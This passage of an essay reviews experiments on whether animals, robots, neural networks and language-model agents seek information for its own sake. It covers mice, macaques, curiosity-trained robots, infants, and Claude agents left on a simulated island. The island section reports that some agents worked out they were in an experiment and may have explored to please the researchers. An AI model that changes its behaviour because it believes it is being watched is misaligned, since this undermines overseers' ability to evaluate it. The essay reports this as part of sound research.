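| Test | Sensing as a means to a task | Information as a reward in itself | Active inference | Value maintenance |
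|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the information useless | Stops looking | Keeps looking while there is something to learn | Keeps looking if this costs it little that it prefers | Stops, unless exploring is one of its values |
| Put a price on useless information | Pays nothing | Pays up to a fixed amount per bit | Pays until the loss outweighs the information, both in nats | Pays nothing, or pays less as its needs become urgent |
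| Raise the reward for the task | Looks more, but only at what matters for the task | No change, if information is its whole objective | Turns from irrelevant information to relevant information | Looks more only if it needs the reward |
| Remove the task | Stops looking | Explores until nothing is left to learn | Explores, because only the information term is left | Looks for whatever its upkeep requires |
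| Delete the goal | The goal stays lost | The goal stays lost | The goal stays lost, unless the agent relearns its preferences | The goal returns, if the agent possesses it in Goertzel's sense |

These predictions assume that the agent has had time to adjust. The robot that searched for a croissant kept scanning for it after its grasping was switched off, although its training had never rewarded it for gaining information. A habit can therefore look like curiosity for a while, so the experimenter has to give the agent time to learn that the information no longer helps.

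The information also has to be useless for everything the agent might want, not just for the experimenter's task. A monkey doesn't know that the experiment will never change. If it sees a small chance that a cue will matter tomorrow, attending to the cue today has some value as a means. It helps to make the monkey give up some reward to see the cue, because a small chance of later use can justify giving up only a small amount.

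Active inference is the hardest view to test, because a theorist can choose which preferences to attribute to the agent after seeing its behaviour. A fair test would be to estimate the preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict another, such as whether the agent in the maze goes to the coloured panel or to the cue.

### Mice that walk closer to see

In *Visual uncertainty and task demands shape active sensing strategies in mice* (2026), Benquet, Sainsbury and colleagues studied how mice, which have poor eyesight, look at things. They trained the mice to tell a white teardrop from a black one on a screen and walk to the side of the arena that matched the white one. The mice moved freely while an overhead camera tracked them 100 times a second and a computer redrew the scene from each mouse's current position.

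Once the mice knew the task, the researchers added virtual walls that hid most of both teardrops and left a narrow gap in the middle. In the hardest condition of the first experiment, a mouse could see only 10% of each teardrop from the starting area, and more came into view as it walked towards the screen.

When the teardrops were mostly hidden, the mice went closer before choosing, slowed down and took more winding paths, according to *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions*, an account by EPFL, the Swiss university where the study's leader works. Some turned back halfway when they saw something new. Across five levels of hiding, the mice went closer the less they could see, and in the hardest conditions those that went closer also tended to choose correctly more often. The mice went closer the first time they met the walls, so they had not learned to do so by trial and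 error in that task.

Benquet and colleagues call the behaviour infotaxis, meaning that the animals navigate to seek information. They use the term more loosely than Vergassola's work on smell, where the searcher chooses its moves only by how much they reduce entropy. The mice were doing a task, and a mouse that wanted only to choose correctly would also walk closer.

Both motives give the mouse much more reason to approach the screen when walls hide most of the teardrops, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a mouse at the start is right 60% of the time with the walls and 88% without them, and walking up to the screen raises both figures to 90%. With the walls, the approach gains 0.50 bits of information and adds 30 percentage points to the mouse's chance of success. Without them, it gains 0.06 bits and adds 2 points.

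The experimenters could separate the motives by treating either side as correct. Walking closer would still reveal the teardrops hidden by the walls, but the information would be useless. After enough trials, a mouse that cared only about the task should walk straight to the nearer side, while a curious mouse might still go and look.

### Information that changes nothing

The neuroscientists Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka ran this kind of test in a series of studies that began in 2009, in which macaques chose between targets that led to a small or a large reward. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with three targets. A cue showed the monkey which reward was coming every time after one target, half the time after another, and never after the third. The cue could not change the reward.

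If the two rewards are equally likely, these targets provide 1 bit, half a bit and 0 bits of information, and none helps a monkey get more reward. A monkey that cared only about the reward should have had no preference. But the monkeys strongly preferred the target that was always informative to the one that was sometimes informative, and preferred that one to the target that never was.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. These neurons responded differently to the same clear cue depending on which target the monkey had chosen. After the half-informative target, a clear cue gives half a bit more information than the monkey could expect, while after the fully informative target it gives exactly the expected amount. They concluded that the neurons signal both these differences, which they called information prediction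 errors, and errors in predicting reward. They took this as evidence that animals value information in itself.

Mice show a similar preference and will give something up to satisfy it. Thau (2026), in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*, reports an experiment in which Jennifer Bussell and colleagues gave thirsty mice a choice of two ports with the same chance of a sip of water. At one port, an odour always indicated whether water was coming, while the odours at the other port did not predict it. The mice chose the informative port 78% of the time and entered it 220 milliseconds faster on average.

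The researchers then reduced the water at the informative port. The mice still preferred it as long as the shortfall was no more than about 4 to 6 microlitres. Let $p$ be the chance of water, $d$ the shortfall, $I$ the information in bits and $w$ the amount of water that one bit is worth to the mouse. A mouse that values both water and information should choose the informative port if

$$w\,I > p\,d$$

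If water comes on half the visits, the odour provides 1 bit, and the mice valued it at roughly 2 to 3 microlitres of water. This counts against the idea that they wanted only water, and against a homeostatic account in which thirst is the only need, since the mice gave up water they strongly needed. A supporter of that account could add a need for information, which, like a set point for play, should make mice give up more water after a period without information.

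However, the odour may have had one small use, which was to save the mice from licking when no water was coming. At the informative port they waited for the odour before licking, while at the other port they started at once. To make up for the lost water when the odds were even, the licks saved on each dry visit would have to be worth as much to a mouse as the 4 to 6 microlitres it lost on each wet one. Bussell says that she and her colleagues tried many versions of the task before they were convinced that nothing else explained the behaviour.

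Varying the chance of water would be one way to test whether a mouse wants information or wants to save licks. An odour provides 0.47 bits whether water comes on 10% of visits or 90%, so a mouse that wants information should give up the same amount per visit in both cases. If the mouse wants to save licks, it should give up nine times as much when water is rare, because it then has nine times as many dry visits.

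### Enjoying the wait

An animal may want information it cannot use because the information brings something else it values. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that people and animals enjoy looking forward to a reward (economists call this savouring), and that good news makes the wait more enjoyable.

The pleasure of anticipation can't explain the preference on its own. Suppose a reward of size $R$ comes half the time, and the pleasure of waiting is $e$ times the reward the animal expects. An animal that isn't told enjoys $eR/2$ every time. One that is told enjoys $eR$ half the time and nothing otherwise, which is the same on average. The account therefore adds a boost from surprise. Good news raises the expected reward from $R/2$ to $R$, a prediction error of $R/2$, and this increases the pleasure of waiting at a rate $k$. In this simplified version, the advantage of being told is

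$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(e + k\,\tfrac{R}{2}\Big)R \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,eR \;=\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,kR^2$$

Bad news is just as surprising, but it leaves nothing to look forward to, so the boost has no effect.

On this account, the animal seeks information because it makes the wait more pleasant. It still isn't looking in order to get more water, so the narrow instrumental view fails either way. But an agent that wants to know and an agent that wants to savour both choose the informative target, so this choice alone doesn't show which final goal the agent has.

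Studies of people have not settled which explanation is right. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people received advance information that they couldn't use. The results fit both explanations, because the same cards should please someone who values information and increase the pleasure of anticipation. *The value of what's to come* (2020) found that activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain tracked the prediction errors in a savouring model. Those errors include the information prediction errors that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka described, so this result doesn't exclude their explanation.

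In the mouse study, different but overlapping groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to information and to reward. This suggests that the brain doesn't treat information simply as more water. The mice could still have been savouring the water in advance, because looking forward to water isn't the same as drinking it.

Changing the reward would be more informative. If experimenters double every sip, the formula predicts that the advantage of being told will be four times as large, although the odour still provides 1 bit. Lengthening the wait should also matter more to an animal that savours it than to one that wants information. Bad outcomes would show the clearest difference. If a mild shock replaces the water, $R$ is negative and the advantage becomes $-\tfrac{1}{4}kR^2$, so an animal that dreads the wait should avoid the news, while one that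 wants information should still seek it.

### Robots trained with and without curiosity

An experiment can show what a simulated robot's reward does, even though we already know what the robot is rewarded for. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) taught simulated robots to obey commands such as "push red pillar left". Each robot had two wheels, an arm, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them and were tested on the other 120.

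Tinker and colleagues based training on active inference. The robot learns to choose movements $a_t$ that lower

$$G(a_t) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1})\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_{t-1})\big] - r(s_t,a_t) - H(\pi)$$

The first term, curiosity, is the information the robot gains from its latest observation $o_t$ about the hidden causes $z_t$ of what it senses, given its memory $h_{t-1}$ of earlier steps. The second is the reward $r$ for carrying out the command. The last is the entropy of the robot's choice of movements, which favours variety.

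The paper reports that after 60,000 rounds of training, robots with curiosity succeeded on an average of 85.1% of the new commands, compared with 41% for robots without it. Each average covers ten robots. The robots without curiosity kept improving and reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed to reach a similar success rate, but it was not essential to what the robots learned.

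Part of the benefit may come from what the robots were curious about. Whenever a robot achieved a goal on the list, a simulated tutor named that goal, even if it was not the one in the command. The most successful robots were curious about this voice as well as about vision, touch and the position of the arm. A robot that finds the tutor's words informative has a reason to try the actions it will have to perform later, so its curiosity was partly aimed at the task. The number of words also mattered, since success on new commands fell to 29% when robots with the same curiosity had only 48 possible commands.

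This experiment removed the information term and kept the task, so it shows that curiosity can help with a task. But information would be a final goal within the score even if seeking it slowed the robots down. Testing what curiosity does by itself would require removing $r$ and keeping the information term.

In videos from halfway through training, the robots often did things that looked like play and didn't carry out any command. A robot could look like that whether it was exploring for information or failing at its task, so watching the robots isn't enough to tell why they were doing it.

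### Infants and networks that choose what to practise

Infants can explore without an assigned task, and experimenters can't influence them with written instructions. Poli and colleagues tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, according to the abstract in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). They then built the curiosity mechanisms into neural networks that chose for themselves which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise, and placed the networks under physical constraints like those of a brain. Curiosity and these constraints together were enough to produce several features of brains and of thinking.

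Researchers have studied whether infants prefer to look where they are learning. In a 2020 experiment on this question, Poli and colleagues showed infants sequences on a screen in which a cue came before a target, and found that infants look in a way that favours information. A learner that prefers to look where it is learning should leave an activity when its progress slows.

Leaving at that point doesn't prove that learning is a final goal, though. A student preparing for an exam also stops revising a topic when another hour would add little to the mark. Wanting marks and enjoying progress can lead to different choices when some topics count more than others. Suppose an hour on fractions would improve a student's accuracy by 1 point and an hour on maps by 5, but fractions count ten times as much in the exam. A student who wants marks should practise fractions, and one who enjoys progress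 should practise maps. An experimenter could set up the same conflict for a network by making one of the 20 tasks count more in a later test.

The networks' result shows that curiosity and brain-like constraints can produce these features together. Other ways of choosing tasks might produce them too, just as the simulated robots eventually learned most of their commands without curiosity. The researchers also built the networks' curiosity in. The infants may seek information for its own sake, or for the pleasure that learning gives them.

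### Thirteen agents on an island

Researchers can try removing the task from a language-model agent, which can describe what it is doing. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents ran on the model Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program for writing software. They perceived the island as text and acted with six commands, such as moving, jumping and throwing. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several platforms, the highest called the Spire.

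Every hour the researchers restored the island and cleared each agent's current session, but the agents kept the notes and programs they had written. Over the 30 hours the agents stacked towers, climbed, laid out pictures in cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that objects flew much higher if it threw them while jumping, and guessed that the objects kept some of its own speed. It then predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high as one made from the ground, and it was right.

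Each agent then had one hour to work on each of four goals it had not known about. Thirteen fresh copies with empty notes got the same goals.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
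| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The figure of 10.3 objects against 3.5 is correct, but it comes from one of the goals on which experience helped most. The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting passages from the notes and running the agents with the edited notes five times on each goal. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. Without its notes on this, it built two towers instead of six, while its results on the other goals stayed the same.

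Notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the claim. Another wrote that jumping was useless for climbing. It never set foot on a platform in 30 hours, and its false belief closed off most of the island.

The results show that the exploration was useful, but not that the agents explored for that reason, since they didn't know about the later goals. Usefulness doesn't show that they explored for its own sake either, because both motives can lead to useful exploration. For example, an animal that opens empty shells because it enjoys doing so also becomes better at getting food.

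### What the island agents were told

Cloos and colleagues describe their instructions as minimal, with no mention of a specific task, reward or activity. The first message was just "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic reply, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

But each agent also had a file describing its character, and instructions to embody that character. The file included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and "You love exploring and learning new things." According to the caption of the paper's first picture, the researchers "ask it to be curious and to explore".

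An agent that follows an instruction to explore is doing what somebody asked, even if it picks the activities itself. The agents had no specific task, but they did have a general instruction to explore, so either obedience or curiosity could explain their behaviour.

Cloos and colleagues partly tested this by running five more agents without the character file and with a much shorter prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the study's best evidence that the sentence about curiosity didn't cause the exploring, although a test with five agents could easily miss a moderate effect.

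The shorter version still encouraged investigation to some extent. The agents kept their notes template, which has instructions for recording techniques and for stating what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that wants to fill it in properly has a reason to run experiments. The other settings also stayed the same, which would include the message telling agents not to stop.

That message mattered because the agents did not keep going on their own. In long sessions without resets, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Even in the main runs, some rested and answered the automatic message with a single full stop. In early trials without a secure enclosure, some also worked out that they were subjects in an experiment and began writing about what it was testing. An agent that suspects it is in an experiment may explore because it thinks the researchers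 want it to.

The choice of model had a larger effect than the character file. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the same file as the Claude Opus 4.7 agents but took up a much narrower range of activities. Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to explore probably comes partly from how it was made, though each model also ran in a different coding program.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), another study of language-model agents without a task, has a similar problem. Its prompt described the agents as having no external task and being free to do what they wanted, but also as "designed for continuous exploration".

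A cleaner test would vary the instructions. One group of agents could have a file saying they are content to sit still, another a file saying they are curious, and a third no file at all. Every agent could have a notebook without a template and permission to stop. If the contented agents explored as much as the curious ones, the instructions would explain little of the exploring. If the contented agents sat still, the exploring would look much more like a result of following instructions.

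The island would also suit the deletion test. Cloos and colleagues deleted knowledge, but not a goal. After 15 hours, they could remove the character file from the agents that have it and erase the notes of half of those agents. If only the agents that kept their notes went on exploring, their own records would be sustaining the disposition, as Goertzel's idea of possession requires. If both halves went on exploring, the disposition would probably lie in the model's fixed weights, and the agents' activity would have played no part in sustaining it.

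### Why no choice reveals an owner

The best ways to tell whether an agent seeks information as a means or as a final goal are to make the information useless and to make the agent give something up to get it. The experimenter must also rule out any small uses the information still has and the pleasure of anticipation. Changing the reward helps rule out anticipation. Removing the task is less decisive, because the agent may be preparing for a task that nobody has mentioned or following an instruction that the experimenter didn't recognize as one.

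A short program could pass the tests that the mice passed. If it scores 1 for each microlitre of water and 2.5 for each bit, and water comes on half its visits, it will choose the informative port whenever the shortfall is less than 5 microlitres. With a little randomness added, it would choose that port 78% of the time. Information is a final goal for this program, and an experimenter could discover that without seeing the code. But the program's choices would be the same whether a programmer set the 2.5, evolution selected it in a simulated world, or the program's own activity kept it from fading.

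Most people would still say that the mouse's curiosity is its own and the program's isn't, because the mouse is alive or has something to lose. That reason doesn't depend on the experiment's results. To test it, researchers would have to vary what keeps the goal in place, and none of these studies did. Even if an agent passed a deletion test by restoring its goal, the result would persuade only those who think a goal belongs to whatever restores it. An enactivist who starts from metabolism would still want to know what happens to the agent's body if the goal never comes back.
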